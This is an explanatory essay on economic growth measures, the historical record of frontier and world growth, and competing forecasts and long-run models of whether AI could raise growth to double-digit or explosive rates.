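# Economic growth and whether technology could sharply accelerate it

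## GDP, growth rates and what would count as a sharp rise

Economic growth is the rise in the quantity of goods and services that an economy produces. It has been remarkably steady in the richest countries. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for some 150 years, according to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. World output has lately grown by roughly 3% a year. This is a little faster because population has grown too and poorer countries have been catching up. Some economists and AI developers argue that technology, above all AI able to do the work of employees and researchers, could raise these rates to 10%, 30% or more. Most economists expect far less. People on both sides use the same words for different quantities, and a growth rate that sounds modest can describe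 an enormous change, so the dispute is hard to follow without a few definitions.

### Measures of output

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all final goods and services a country produces in a year. To avoid double counting, statisticians include the loaf a household buys but not the flour the baker bought to make it. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for price changes. If spending on a country's output rises 5% in a year while prices rise 3%, real GDP grows by about 2%. GDP omits unpaid work and much of the benefit of free services, so it tracks welfare only roughly.

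GDP per person is real GDP divided by population, and it is closer than total GDP to what people mean when they say a country is getting richer. Total GDP growth is roughly growth per person plus population growth, so a country where GDP per person grows 2% and population grows 0.5% has GDP growth of about 2.5%. At such low rates, forecasters who agree can give figures that differ by a quarter because one is forecasting GDP growth and the other growth per person.

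Gross world product (GWP) is the real GDP of all countries added together. Many economists split its growth into three parts: growth per person in the frontier economies, catch-up growth and population growth. A frontier economy is a country at or near the highest productivity in the world, so it cannot grow by copying others. Countries behind the frontier can, and some have grown very fast this way. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025), a compendium of published predictions, quotes Epoch AI researchers who put the peak growth rates of East Asian economies in the twentieth century at about 12% a year. Individual countries have therefore grown at double-digit rates while borrowing foreign technology, but neither a frontier economy nor the world as a whole has sustained such growth.

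The last measure, total factor productivity (TFP), is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and economists use it as their usual gauge of technology. They commonly write output as

Y = A × L^0.6 × K^0.4

where L is labour, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and A is TFP. The exponents match the shares of American income that go to workers and to owners of capital, about 60% and 40%. Nobody observes A directly. Suppose that hours of work rise 1% in a year, the stock of capital rises 3% and output rises 3%. Labour accounts for 0.6 points of that growth and capital for 1.2, which leaves 1.2 points for TFP.

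Forecasts of AI's effect are often for TFP, and they understate the effect on GDP. Higher TFP makes it worth buying more machines, which raise output per worker further. Economists at the OECD estimated in 2024 that AI could add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth over a decade. According to Cunningham, they equated this with 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points of growth in output per unit of labour.

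### Doubling times and levels

Growth is exponential when output rises by the same percentage every year. An economy of size Y₀ that grows at rate g has the size Y₀ × (1 + g)^t after t years. To find the doubling time T, set (1 + g)^T equal to 2 and take logarithms:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

A rich and a poor country that grow at the same rate double their GDP in the same number of years, whatever its starting size.

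| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times today's | 1.8 times |
| 5% | 14 years | 2.1 times | 4.3 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 8.1 times | 66 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | 2,620 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 32,768 times | about 1 billion times |

Most people have poor intuitions about growth rates and better ones about how much richer a country becomes. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) therefore recommend first deciding how much richer a country will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich, which most people would consider a great deal, requires growth of 4.7% a year. Becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6% a year, and at that rate the country would be a hundred times as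 rich after 30 years.

Moll and Imas add that growth would not jump to its new rate overnight, and that a slow start means growth must be faster later to reach the same level. If growth stays at 2% for the first five of the 15 years, doubling by the end requires 6.1% a year in the remaining ten, and a tenfold increase requires almost 25%. At 2% a year, output per person multiplies about twentyfold in 150 years, which is the increase the United States has seen since the 1870s. At 30% a year, the same increase would take a little over eleven years.

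People often confuse percentage points with percentages, and multiples with percentage growth. A rise in growth from 2% to 3% is a rise of one percentage point, but it is also a 50% rise in the rate, and headlines use both figures. An economy that triples in a year has grown by 200%, not 300%, because the first 100% is what it started with.

### From a one-time gain to a singularity

Predictions that AI will "boost growth" cover at least five different claims. The mildest is a level effect, a one-time rise in output after which growth returns to its old rate. In 2023, for example, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise world GDP by 7% over ten years. Spread evenly, that would add about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth for a decade and nothing afterwards.

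Unlike a one-time gain in output, a lasting rise in the growth rate compounds, even if it is only a point or two. A 2023 scenario by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, summarised by Cunningham, combines both effects. They supposed that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that these workers produce about 60% of the economy's value, which gives a one-time gain of 18%. They also added one point of permanent annual growth to an official projection of 1.5% productivity growth, reasoning that more productive researchers innovate faster. After 20 years, output in the scenario is 1.18 × 1.025^20, or 1.93 times its starting value, compared with 1.35 times in the baseline. The cumulative effect of the extra point of growth exceeds the 18% gain after about 17 years.

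While the change is under way, a one-time gain in the level of GDP can look the same in the data as a lasting rise in its growth rate. A level gain of 18% spread over ten years adds 1.7 percentage points to growth in each of those years, and in the fifth year nobody could tell from GDP alone whether the faster growth would last. Large enough level effects also matter in their own right. In *Situational Awareness*, an essay on the coming decade of AI, the former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner (2024) gives the example of a country that raises its spending on science from 1% to 20% of GDP. In the standard theory, growth would be much faster for decades, then eventually fall back to its old rate because ideas get harder to find.

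Double-digit growth means 10% a year or more. Davidson counts a rise to 4% as part of what he calls the standard story, the family of forecasts that extend the recent past, so a speed-up stops being ordinary somewhere between about 5% and 10%. Korinek and Donghyun Suh published a model in 2024 in which growth reaches about 18% a year if machines can do all human tasks within 20 years. Korinek also co-wrote the scenario with one additional percentage point of growth, so the gap between the two figures comes from their assumptions and has little to do with rival schools of economics. The one-point scenario assumes that AI helps office workers, while the 2024 model assumes that it replaces all workers.

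Explosive growth means growth in gross world product (GWP) of at least 30% a year, the threshold Davidson uses. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review of the arguments by two researchers at Epoch AI, makes this more precise by requiring GWP in some year to exceed 130% of its maximum over all previous years. This excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 60 and it climbed back to 90 the next year, output would have grown by 50%, but this would not count because it would still be below its earlier peak. Erdil and Besiroglu also require that statistical agencies measure output, including new products, at least as well as those in today's frontier economies do.

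Growth is accelerating, or super-exponential, when the percentage growth rate rises over time, however slowly. Hyperbolic growth is accelerating growth whose formula reaches infinity at a finite date, called the singularity. Erdil and Besiroglu model the yearly increase in output, Y, as proportional to Y^c. Growth is exponential when c equals 1, and each doubling takes less time than the one before when c is above 1.

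If c = 2, the growth rate is proportional to output. If growth starts at 2.5% a year, output first doubles after 20 years, when the growth rate reaches 5%. The next doublings take 10 years, 5 years, 2.5 years and so on. Together these doublings never take more than 40 years, so the formula predicts infinitely many of them within that time. For the first 20 years, nothing about the economy would look alarming. Davidson reports that a curve of this type, which his colleague David Roodman fitted to estimates of GWP going back to 10,000 BCE, reaches infinity by 2047. Output cannot be infinite, so the formula must stop describing the economy by the date of the singularity. Davidson lists such infinities among the objections to these models.

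The literature uses the word "explosive" inconsistently. Erdil and Besiroglu, summarising an earlier review by Philip Trammell and Korinek, apply it to growth rates that increase without bound or to output that approaches infinity, but soon afterwards define it by the 30% threshold. Aschenbrenner writes of explosive progress in AI research, which concerns the quality of software and may or may not show up in GDP. Growth can also accelerate without being explosive. In the data that Davidson uses, world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year. An economy that grew at a constant 30% would meet the 30% threshold without accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu derive such a case from a model with no technological progress, in which the stock of AI workers grows with investment.

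### Who expects very fast growth

The claim in dispute is that technology, chiefly AI, could raise growth in the frontier economies or the world to double digits, and perhaps above 30%, within this century. Davidson's June 2021 report made a careful version of this claim. He called growth in gross world product above 30% by 2100 "plausible but far from certain" and argued against ruling it out, though he also considered stagnation highly plausible.

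Aschenbrenner's essay of June 2024 is much bolder about dates. He worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, and has since founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence, according to his profile at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024). He expects that in the 2030s AI will compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and writes that growth could then reach 30% a year and beyond, "quite possibly multiple doublings a year". Two doublings a year is growth of 300%. He allows that GDP growth could be delayed or held down if regulation reserves work for human lawyers and doctors, society resists the spread of robot factories, or families prefer human nannies.

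Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, dismisses 300%. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that "we may get 10-20% per year growth in the economy". He was arguing for restraint, because computing power for AI was tripling every year and could not keep doing so for long if the economy that pays for it grew far more slowly. Moll and Imas cite a similar range, 10 to 15%, from his interview with the *New York Times* that month. He did not give Patel a country or a starting year for this growth, so the statement is difficult to check against future statistics. He also worried that growth might reach 50% around Silicon Valley and barely change elsewhere. That would have little effect on GWP. If a region with 2% of world output grew by 50% while everyone else stayed at 3%, the world total would grow by 3.9% in the first year.

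Others at Anthropic seem to have gone further. Moll and Imas quote a post, endorsed by Elon Musk, in which Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100% a year, but the quoted words could also mean two doublings over the decade, which would require growth of only 14.9% a year.

That is close to the fastest of the three scenarios for the United States up to 2030 in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* (September 2026). In the modest scenario, AI leaves GDP in 2030 1.6% higher than it would otherwise be. In the middle one, growth runs at twice its normal rate and GDP ends 8.3% higher. In the extreme one, growth reaches 15% a year and GDP ends 32.4% higher. Anthropic gives the doubling time at 15% growth as 4.5 years, while the formula above gives 5.0. Anthropic attaches no probabilities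 to the scenarios. The extreme one probably requires AI that improves itself and is adopted quickly, and some of the economists who reviewed the work told the company to treat it as a thought experiment. Korinek co-wrote the work, so its 15% does not independently confirm his earlier 18%.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both have money at stake in the success of AI, and their expectations are unusual even within their own industry. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 survey, covered academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and members of the public. The median respondent in every group, including AI company employees, expected American GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, half a percentage point more than the usual medium-run forecasts.

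## Steady growth in the richest countries since the nineteenth century

The United States has been at or near the productivity frontier since the late nineteenth century, and economists usually use its growth to measure growth at the frontier. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones 2015) reports that US GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, rose nearly 17-fold, from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014. Over that period it stayed close to a trend of 2% growth a year. The Great Depression cut output per person by nearly 20% in four years but had little lasting effect, and by 1939 the economy was passing its earlier peak.

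The early part of the series is less reliable than the later part. Official American estimates begin in 1929, and economic historians reconstructed everything earlier, as Rhode and Sutch explain in *Estimates of National Product Before 1929*. In 2015 Jones took his figures before 1929 from Angus Maddison, who spent decades assembling historical national accounts. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (2023), Jones used a different reconstruction and found the same 2% trend. Maddison's successors maintain his work as the Maddison Project. Its current release, *Maddison Project Database 2023* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2023), covers 169 countries up to 2022 and is the usual source for comparing countries before official statistics existed.

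### Growth by period

Growth has been faster than average in some periods and slower in others. In the table, the figures for GDP per person up to 2007 are from Jones. The last one is from Motahar's *U.S. Economic Growth* (2025), a set of teaching notes based on official data. The figures for output per hour cover private business and are also from Jones, except the one for the period since 2007, which is from *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) by the think tank ITIF.

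| Period | GDP per person, growth per year | Output per hour, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1929 | 1.8% | no comparable figure |
| 1950–1973 | 2.5% | 3.3% (from 1948) |
| 1973–1995 | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 1995–2007 | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Since 2007 | 1.2% | 1.6% |

Whether growth sped up within these 150 years depends on where one divides the period. Jones finds that output per person grew 1.76% a year before 1929 and 2.23% a year from 1929 to 2007. Had growth stayed at the earlier rate, output per person in 2007 would have been about 30% lower. If one divides the period at 1950 instead, the difference almost disappears, with growth of 2.06% a year in the half-century before and 2.16% after. Growth has been "steady" in the sense that its average over several decades stayed between roughly 1.8% and 2.5%, at least until 2007.

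Growth since 2007 has been slower than in any earlier period in the table. If GDP per person had kept growing by 2% a year after 2007, it would have been about 15% higher in 2025 than it was. Motahar's growth rate for 2021 to 2025 is much higher, at 2.5% a year, but those years include the rebound from the pandemic.

Total US GDP grew 2.1% in 2025, the latest full year available, according to the third estimate by the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), cited in ABA Banking Journal's *ABA DataBank* (2026). Growth in 2024 was 2.8%, according to CBS News' *Economic growth late last year was much weaker than previously thought*. The 2025 figure is provisional because BEA's annual update of September 2026 reopened every quarter from the start of 2021, as its *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) had announced. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts world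 growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports these figures and the IMF's forecast of 2.3% US growth in both 2026 and 2027. The IMF credits investment in AI infrastructure with part of the world economy's resilience. This spending on buildings, chips and power equipment would show up in GDP whether or not AI later made anyone more productive.

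Growth in a single quarter is a poor guide to the trend. American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.4% in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.5% in the fourth. BEA first put growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4%, then raised it to 4.3% a month later in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That revision of 0.9 percentage points is nearly half the long-run growth rate. Finding an early sign of AI in the figures will therefore take several years of data.

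### What a steady trend is evidence for

Since 1870, Americans have acquired electric light and power, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, semiconductors, personal computers and the internet. Several of these are general-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy and change how most work is done. In a 2026 article quoted by Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones observes that none of them seems to have changed the long-run growth rate. A desktop machine now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet growth has been a little slower since 1973 than before. Someone told in 1970 how much computing power would increase might well have expected the economy to become unrecognisable.

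This steady growth is good evidence against assuming that a technology will speed up growth just because it is powerful. Very powerful technologies have arrived repeatedly without lastingly changing the trend, though some did raise growth for a while. From 1995 to 2001, during the boom in information technology, GDP per person grew 2.55% a year, compared with 1.82% in the two decades before. If computers and the internet caused all of that difference, after six years they had made output per person about 4% higher than it would otherwise have been, which is a fairly small rise in the level of output rather than a lasting rise in its growth rate.

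Steady growth does not show that new technologies contributed nothing, because growth might have slowed without them. Jones (2026) raises this possibility in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, suggesting that the great inventions may have kept growth from slowing and that AI may be the latest of them, sustaining 2% growth for another few decades. If so, electricity contributed a great deal, but the growth trend does not reveal its contribution because nobody can observe the United States without it. An economist who expects AI only to keep growth at 2% could still consider it the most important technology of the century.

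The trend, though long, should not be treated as a law of nature, because it covers one country over 150 years, with perhaps half a dozen technologies on the scale of electricity, and growth was far slower before that. Economic theory adds less independent support than it seems to. The economist Nicholas Kaldor put sustained growth in output per worker first in his 1961 list of facts about growth (Jones and Romer 2010), and Jones notes that the main modern theories were designed with the steady trend in mind. A model built to produce constant growth will forecast constant growth, so its forecast of 2% partly reflects that assumption.

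The case for acceleration also rests on the possibility that AI could do nearly all tasks. Earlier machines took over some tasks and left people to do the rest, including most of the research, so they would be a poor guide to such an AI. Jones, the economist most associated with the 2% line, calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, though he expects the tasks that remain with people to delay the gains. He sees the 2% line as a reason to expect slow change, but does not claim that it rules out a large one.

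### Gordon's exceptional century

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from much the same history. He argues that the century from 1870 to 1970 was exceptional because a group of inventions changed daily life in ways that could happen only once. Electricity, running water, the internal combustion engine and modern medicine gave American households light, reduced their physical work and lengthened their lives. A house can be connected to the water main only once, and travel went from the speed of a horse to that of a jet and then stopped getting faster. He thinks computers and the internet changed a narrower part of life. He had set out the statistical part of his argument in an earlier paper, *Productivity Growth Over the Last Century*, which used American productivity data from 1891 onwards to forecast the next 20 years.

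Gordon also lists forces that would slow growth even if invention continued at its recent pace. The baby boomers are retiring, schooling is no longer improving much, debt is high, and rising inequality means that most households receive a smaller share of any growth. He predicts that GDP per person will grow more slowly than in any extended period since the late nineteenth century.

Gordon's exceptional century is hard to find in GDP per person. Jones's figures imply growth of about 2.1% a year from 1870 to 1973 and 1.9% from 1973 to 2007, which is only a small slowdown. Gordon's case is stronger when the measure is output per hour. Working hours fell substantially between 1870 and 1970, from a little over 60 a week in manufacturing, according to Merchants and Mechanics' *One Hundred and Fifty Years of American Growth* (2017). Americans were taking part of their gains as free time, which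 GDP leaves out. Then the baby boomers and many more women took jobs, so hours per person rose and held up GDP per person while productivity growth slowed. Output per hour in private business grew 3.3% a year from 1948 to 1973 and half as fast over the next two decades.

One reply to Gordon is that growth in output per hour recovered to 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2007, which counts against the view that the important inventions were over by 1970. But the recovery did not last. Jones (2023) reports that TFP in private business grew 1.1% a year from 1990 to 2003 and 0.6% a year since.

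Others reply that the slowdown is partly an illusion, since official output misses the value of free services such as search engines. Jones checks this against manufacturing, whose output statisticians have traditionally measured best. If unmeasured digital services explained the slowdown, manufacturing should show stronger productivity growth than the rest of the economy. Its growth is weaker, with TFP growth falling from 1.6% a year before 2003 to 0.4% after, and essentially none since 2005. Unmeasured free services are therefore unlikely to explain the slowdown as a whole.

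A third group accepts the slowdown but disputes that it is permanent. ITIF favours a theory of long waves, in which growth is fast while a general-purpose technology is spreading and slow once businesses have exhausted it, until the next one arrives. The theory fits the past reasonably well, but there have been so few waves that almost any theory of this kind would. Jones agrees with Gordon about education. He attributes about half a percentage point of the 2% trend since the 1950s to the rise in schooling, which has nearly stalled. As a counterweight, he points to the growing number of people able to do research. China and India each have as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined, and until recently few of them could take part. Rich countries also wasted much of their own talent. In 1960, 94% of American doctors, lawyers and managers were white men, and by 2010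 the share was 60%.

Gordon's forecast has held up well so far. Growth has averaged 1.2% a year since 2007, below the 1.8% of 1870 to 1929. The financial crisis does not fully explain the difference, because the recent period starts just before a recession and ends in a year of ordinary growth. Sceptics of fast growth do not always notice that Gordon's argument also allows for it. If growth depends on which inventions happen to come along, 2% was never guaranteed. A lack of great inventions would pull growth below that rate, and an invention more important than electricity could push growth above it.

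### Catch-up growth in East Asia

According to their national accounts, Japan in the 1960s, South Korea in the 1970s and China in the 2000s each grew by about 10% a year for a decade, which multiplies output by 2.6. These cases count against the claim that no economy can grow that fast for long because firms, workers and governments cannot change quickly enough. Growth per person was somewhat lower because their populations were growing too. Some economists think China's official figures overstate its growth, but even large corrections would leave it several times faster than American growth.

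The chance to copy foreign technology was only part of these countries' advantage in catching up. Workers in a country far behind the frontier have little equipment, so each additional factory or power station raises output by a lot, and moving people from small farms into factories raises it further. Economists who studied the East Asian cases in the 1990s found that TFP had grown surprisingly slowly there, as Jones (2015) notes. Most of the growth came from more capital, more workers and better schooling. Under the production formula in the first section, output grows 6.6% a year without any improvement in technology if capital grows 12% a year and labour 3%.

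Catch-up growth ends when a country reaches the frontier and has nothing left to copy. A country with a tenth of the frontier's output per person would catch up in about 35 years if its output per person grew 9% a year while the frontier's grew 2%. In practice, growth slows well before a country catches up. Japan has averaged about 1% a year or less since the early 1990s. China grew 5% in 2025, and the IMF expects 4.5% in 2026 and 4% in 2027, according to SteelOrbis' *IMF forecasts global economic growth to slow to 3.1 percent in 2026* (2026), while India, which is much poorer, is still growing at about 7%.

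A frontier economy cannot match East Asia's growth by investing more in the same way, because it already has a great deal of equipment per worker and adding more of the same kinds brings smaller and smaller returns. In the United States, capital has grown roughly in line with output since 1948, and the rise in the ratio of capital to output explains only about 0.1 percentage points of the 2.5% annual growth in output per hour. Total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for 2.0 points. Three East Asian economies built, moved and retrained at the speed that 10% growth requires, under quite different governments, which answers the objection that societies cannot change that fast. Their experience does not show whether new technology can arrive at that speed, which a frontier economy would need unless machines could replace workers, so that investment could expand the supply of labour as well as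 capital.

### The fastest growth at the frontier

Since official statistics began in 1929, the United States has had double-digit growth only while recovering from the Great Depression and during the Second World War. Real GDP rose by about 11% in 1934 and 13% in 1936, as businesses put idle workers and factories back to use. It rose by more than 15% in each of 1941, 1942 and 1943, as the government employed the remaining idle resources and shifted the economy to weapons production. Output fell sharply in 1946 after the military orders stopped. A rich economy with spare capacity and a single overriding purpose can expand very quickly, but growth that comes from using idle resources cannot be sustained.

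The best peacetime decade for American growth in Motahar's data, which begin in 1947, is 1961 to 1970, when GDP grew 4.3% a year and GDP per person 3.0%. In Britain, the productivity leader for most of the nineteenth century, GDP per person grew little more than 1% a year. GDP growth of 10% a year in a frontier economy would be more than double the 1961 to 1970 American rate, and 30% would be about seven times that rate.

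## Whether growth has sped up over the last ten thousand years

The steady 2% growth of the frontier economies covers only about 150 years. Estimates for the whole world go back to 10,000 BCE, around the beginnings of farming, and show that growth has sped up enormously since then. In the data behind Davidson's report, growth in gross world product first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Scholars broadly agree that the world economy grows faster now than it did in antiquity, but they disagree about how the rise happened. A single process may have sped growth up for ten thousand years, in which case the recent steadiness looks like an interruption, or growth may have jumped once or twice for particular reasons, in which case there may be no long-run acceleration to resume. Most of the evidence that would settle this comes from before 1500, where the figures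 are weakest.

### Where the figures come from

Most estimates of ancient output are estimates of population multiplied by a guess at income. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) puts gross world product in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, which is 4 million people times $400 a year, Angus Maddison's figure for a subsistence income. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so growth in output before then was mostly growth in population. Roodman's series reaches $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019, about 15 doublings since 10,000 BCE. Almost nine of them took the nearly 12,000 years before 1820, and the rest took the two centuries after it.

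Maddison estimated world income per person from 1820 onwards, converting currencies at rates that keep purchasing power constant, according to Equitable Growth, a Washington research centre. For earlier periods, the economic historian Brad De Long inferred income from population growth. Hanson (2000) explains that De Long had noticed that world population growth rose in a straight line with income per person between about 1850 and 1950, and he used that line to estimate income in earlier centuries. De Long's series for gross world product is therefore not independent evidence about ancient economies. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* plots his data and finds that growth rose roughly in line with the size of the economy, but the early part of the graph largely repeats the population estimates.

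Those population estimates come mainly from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. For dates after 200 BCE, they could use Roman and Chinese censuses, but for earlier dates they had only archaeology and anthropology. They defended their method by writing that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." They put the world population in 4000 BCE at 7 million, while an earlier estimate by Edward Deevey puts it at 86.5 million. For the time of Christ, published estimates range from 133 million to 300 million.

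Errors of that size can affect whether growth appears to have sped up or slowed down. The *Atlas* puts world population at 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. Starting from 4 million in 10,000 BCE, average growth then rose from 0.037% a year before the year 1 to 0.061% a year over the next 1,500 years. The midpoints of the demographer John Durand's ranges are 300 million and 510 million. With the same starting point, average growth fell from 0.043% a year to 0.035%.

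### More people, more ideas, more people

The best-known theory of the long acceleration, from the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), combines two old ideas. Thomas Malthus held that population grows until it uses up whatever the available technology can produce. Other economists had argued that a larger population contains more inventors. An invention takes the same work to make however many people use it, so a larger population gets more inventions and everyone can use all of them.

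Kremer begins with output in a farming economy:

Y = A × P^a

where A is technology, P is population and a is about two-thirds. Land is fixed, so he sets it to 1 and it drops out of the formula. Because a is below 1, adding people to the same land lowers output per person, which is A / P^(1−a). In the Malthusian part of the model, income above subsistence makes the population grow and income below it makes the population shrink. Population therefore settles where output per person equals the subsistence level, and it can rise only when A rises. With a at two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people. In general, population grows 1/(1−a) times as fast as technology.

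Next he assumes that every person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions, and technology grows at the rate g × P, where g measures how inventive each person is. Putting the two parts together, population grows at the rate k × P, where k is g/(1−a). Written as a yearly increase:

dP/dt = k × P²

This has a simple solution. The reciprocal of population, 1/P, changes at the rate −(1/P²) × dP/dt, which equals −k. So 1/P falls by the same amount every year and must reach zero at some date T. It follows that 1/P = k(T − t), or

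P = 1 / (k(T − t))

In hyperbolic growth, population doubles whenever the time left before date T is cut in half, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. This pattern follows from two assumptions that each seem reasonable.

One objection to Kremer's model is that China and India had very large populations but were poor for most of the twentieth century. Kremer replies that ideas cross borders, so the model applies to the world as a whole. He notes that Belgium is rich because it can use technology invented elsewhere. He also allows that poor people may invent less, and shows that this can leave populous countries poorer than others without changing the model's long-run prediction for the world.

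### Kremer's test on world population

Kremer tested the prediction with population estimates from one million BCE to 1990. He plotted the population growth rate in each of 37 periods against the population at the start of the period. The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.524, so each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year. The line passes almost exactly through zero, as the theory requires, and accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The table compares selected growth rates in his data with 0.524 times the population in billions.

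| Year | Population | Growth per year until the next estimate | Growth on Kremer's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 BCE | 50 million | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| 1 CE | 170 million | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1000 | 265 million | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1750 | 720 million | 0.45% | 0.38% |
| 1850 | 1.2 billion | 0.40% | 0.63% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.02% | 1.58% |
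| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.81% | 2.33% |

The match from 1000 to 1900 is good for such a crude model, but much of the high score comes from recent centuries, when growth changed most. The line fits antiquity poorly. Population growth between 1000 and 200 BCE was several times the predicted rate, and it was slower in every period of the next 1,200 years. When Kremer gives long periods more weight, because average growth over a short period is noisier, the line accounts for 62% of the variation.

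He has answers to some of these worries. The slope is about the same if the test starts in 200 BCE, and three rival sets of population estimates give slopes between 0.50 and 0.82. Random errors in the data should also make the pattern he predicts harder to find. If the estimate for some year is too low, growth in the following period comes out too high, so a small population goes with fast growth, the opposite of what he predicts. This argument doesn't cover errors that run in one direction for a thousand years, and the dispute about the year 1 concerns an error of that kind.

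### Regions cut off after the Ice Age

Kremer's other test compares isolated regions, so it doesn't require growth rates. Around 10,000 BCE the ice caps melted, and rising seas flooded the land bridges that had connected the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. For over eleven thousand years these regions exchanged almost no technology. If they began with similar tools and population densities, the larger regions had more inventors and should have advanced further by the time Columbus reconnected them.

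| Region | Land, million km² | People per km², about 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.007 | 0 |

The level of technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and fire-making, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that if technology had nothing to do with population, there would be only a 1 in 24 chance of the four inhabited regions falling into this order.

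The ranking is better evidence than the regression because large errors in the population figures would not change it. But it has only five observations, and the odds of 1 in 24 assume that nothing else about a region varies with its size, whereas larger landmasses also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The model predicts the order of the regions better than their densities. Kremer chose k to match the Old World's density in 1500, which required a value about six times the one from his regression. The model then predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the estimated density. He suggests that the starting population may have been larger than 4 million, and that counting sub-Saharan Africa as part of the Old World overstates how many people shared ideas there.

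### A single curve

The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had drawn the hyperbolic curve in 1960, without any economic theory. They fitted it to two thousand years of world population and projected that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, presumably as a joke. That date is now weeks away. World population is a little over 8 billion, and its growth rate has fallen to about half its 1968 peak of 2.1% a year. Kremer's line gives nearly the same answer, reaching infinity in 2023 if it starts from the 3 billion people of 1960.

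Roodman modeled output instead of population because he considered it a better measure of a society's capacity to innovate. He also built chance into the model, since plagues and wars disrupt growth and the effects persist. When he ran the model thousands of times from 10,000 BCE, actual gross world product mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. When the simulations start from the 2019 level, half the paths reach infinity by 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that the model gives a 50% chance of growth reaching 30% a year by 2043.

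The curve fits the long record well but recent history badly. Roodman fitted the model only to the data before each date and estimated how likely the next figure was. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, so the Industrial Revolution sped growth up more than the earlier trend implied. All four figures since 1990 were low relative to the simulations. To follow the curve, gross world product would have to grow about 11% a year from 2019, reaching $500 trillion in 2037. It has grown roughly 3% a year since 2019.

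Slate Star Codex's *1960*, an essay for general readers, claims that an ancient Egyptian or Roman economist with modern methods could have predicted infinite growth for around the early twenty-first century. Roodman's simulations vary too much to support that confidence. The median path from 10,000 BCE reaches infinity in 1527, one path reaches it before 3000 BCE, and some have not reached it by the year 5000. Because the model allows for so much chance, it can fit almost any history, so its fit to the real one is weaker evidence in its favor.

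In May 2026, Roodman published a further version of the work, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, which keeps the median date of 2047. He argues that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. In his 2020 illustration, doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling technology as well quadruples it. The next round of investment is then four times as large. To get steady growth, an economist has to assume that some of these inputs don't respond to output.

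### Separate modes, or one transition

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, modeled De Long's series as a sequence of exponential growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time. In his fit, the hunting economy doubled about every 224,000 years and the farming economy about every 900. The industrial economy doubles about every 6 years once it has fully displaced farming. Because each new mode starts as a small part of the old economy, growth in total output speeds up gradually and can look like a smooth curve. World output doubled in the 19 years to 2019, so Hanson's industrial mode, like Roodman's curve, implies faster growth than recent decades have had.

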